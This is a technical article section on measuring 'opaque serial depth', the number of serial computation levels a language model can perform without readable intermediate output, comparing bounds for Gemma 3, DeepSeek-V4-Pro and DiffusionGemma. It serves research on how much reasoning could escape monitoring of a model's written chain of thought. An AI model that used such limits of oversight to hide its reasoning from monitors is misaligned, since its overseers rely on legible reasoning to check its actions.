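A polynomial limit on the number of gates has no definite value for a single network. For a network with 10^9 weights, a cubic limit allows 10^27 gates and a tenth-power limit allows 10^90. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a fixed cap of 10^26 gates. Each gate may compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and outputs one 32-bit number.

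If every entry takes a gate, the cap rules out lookup tables on 87 or more bits, because 2^87 is about 1.5 × 10^26. A single gate can act as a table on 64 bits, so a more compact design could reach about 150 bits, which is still only eight tokens of Gemma 3's vocabulary.

Sheffield and colleagues chose the number loosely. They estimate that it is about a million times larger than current frontier models require, and they would raise it for a large group of communicating agents. They expect the exact value to matter little because complexity theorists believe that a modest increase in width can't, in general, greatly reduce the required depth.

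The checkpoint construction, for example, tries every possible list of intermediate states, so a cap of 10^26, or about 2^86, limits each list to 86 bits. Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, carries 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, at every position in the text. Raising the cap a thousandfold would add only 10 bits to the limit.

But this belief is again an unproved lower bound, and it has exceptions. In the A5 example, raising the cap from 10^26 to 10^31 gates would allow tables of sixteen elements, reducing the construction from 8 layers to 6. A shortcut can save far more depth than that if the function has the right structure.

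The depth assigned to a recurrent model depends heavily on finding such a shortcut. Mamba, a type of language model, passes a hidden state from one token to the next. Its updates are linear in the state, so a circuit can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as it can combine an automaton's tables, instead of applying them one at a time. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign it only moderately more depth than a transformer. An ordinary recurrent network has nonlinear updates that don't combine this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give it a bound that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

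### What the measurements give

Both groups calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | Their automatic calculator | Sheffield and colleagues, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 | 1,954 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 | – |

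The automatic figures are about 28% higher because the calculator doesn't make some simplifications, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound from Sheffield and colleagues is less than half the other hand calculation because each of their gates computes more. One gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, and its two inputs can hold four packed 16-bit numbers.

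Their total of 1,954 levels has three parts. In 22 of the model's layers, each position attends only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 73 levels. Four other layers attend to the whole text and take 79 levels each. Choosing the next token takes another 32.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

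L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, each attention head has width 128, and each feedforward network's hidden layer is four times as wide as the model. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 · (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 levels. Doubling the width raises the number of levels by less than 5%, to 7,200, but roughly quadruples the number of weights. Doubling the number of layers instead raises the count to 13,760 and only doubles the number of weights in the layers.

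Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought that was deeper than 17,000 levels. Across open models, depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. They estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training computation keeps growing fivefold per year. They would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which gives a ratio but not an absolute depth.

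### When the count is misleading

A long path can consist mostly of trivial work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro normalises a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers by repeating a simple calculation many times. Each normalisation adds about 100 levels, or about 12,200 in total. Because each one uses only 16 numbers and no learned weights, Sheffield and colleagues regard the high count as a flaw in their definition. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

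Gates that accept 256-bit numbers could compute the whole normalisation in one level. But they could also compute small learned parts of the network in one level, so the definition would need further changes. Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Its attention mechanism updates a running state and adds depth. Sheffield and colleagues think this depth matters, though probably less than the same depth from additional layers.

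The choice of which steps count as readable can change the result much more than the choice of gates. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured a model that writes a block of text by revising all its tokens up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on a draft and a set of vectors. The bound is 23,571 levels if both count as readable and 608,016 if neither does. The model normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which reduces the larger figure to about a third.

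Replacing the vectors with a few of the most probable tokens at each position didn't lower the model's benchmark scores. This supports the smaller figure to the extent that people can understand those tokens.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that every revision adds depth. They proved that a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network can solve only problems in TC0, no matter how many steps it takes. The theorem holds only if the network learns a particular denoising task accurately and the output's dimension doesn't grow with the input, so it may not apply to DiffusionGemma.

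Engels and colleagues used the automatic calculator, and their bounds for the Gemma 4 family range from 8,978 to 21,235. These aren't comparable with the limit of 17,000, which assumes more powerful gates. The highest bound is for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, which uses a fraction of its weights for each token, while the model with 31 billion has a bound of 13,750. This complicates the earlier suggestion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who had calculated only 4,096 levels for a mixture-of-experts model, that such models are probably shallower than others.

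### Comparing a model with a task

These figures are all upper bounds on a model's depth. To show that a model can't do a task in a single pass, we also need a lower bound on the depth the task requires, for circuits under the same cap. Theorists can't prove a large enough bound. Proving that some problem in P needs more than every constant multiple of log n levels would already separate NC1 from P. For an input of 600,000 bits, log n is about 19, while the models have thousands of levels.

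Some tasks that look serial need far less depth than a model has. A gate of the kind Sheffield and colleagues allow can multiply two elements of the group A5, so 4,095 gates in 12 levels can multiply 4,096 elements together. Gemma 3 1B may have up to 1,954 levels. Yet the eight-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained could track only about 110 elements in one pass, which suggests that the trained models used little of their available depth.

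Evaluating a general Boolean circuit may be different. If no circuit under the cap can do it in less depth than going layer by layer, then a 2,000-layer circuit is too deep for Gemma 3 1B to evaluate in one pass.
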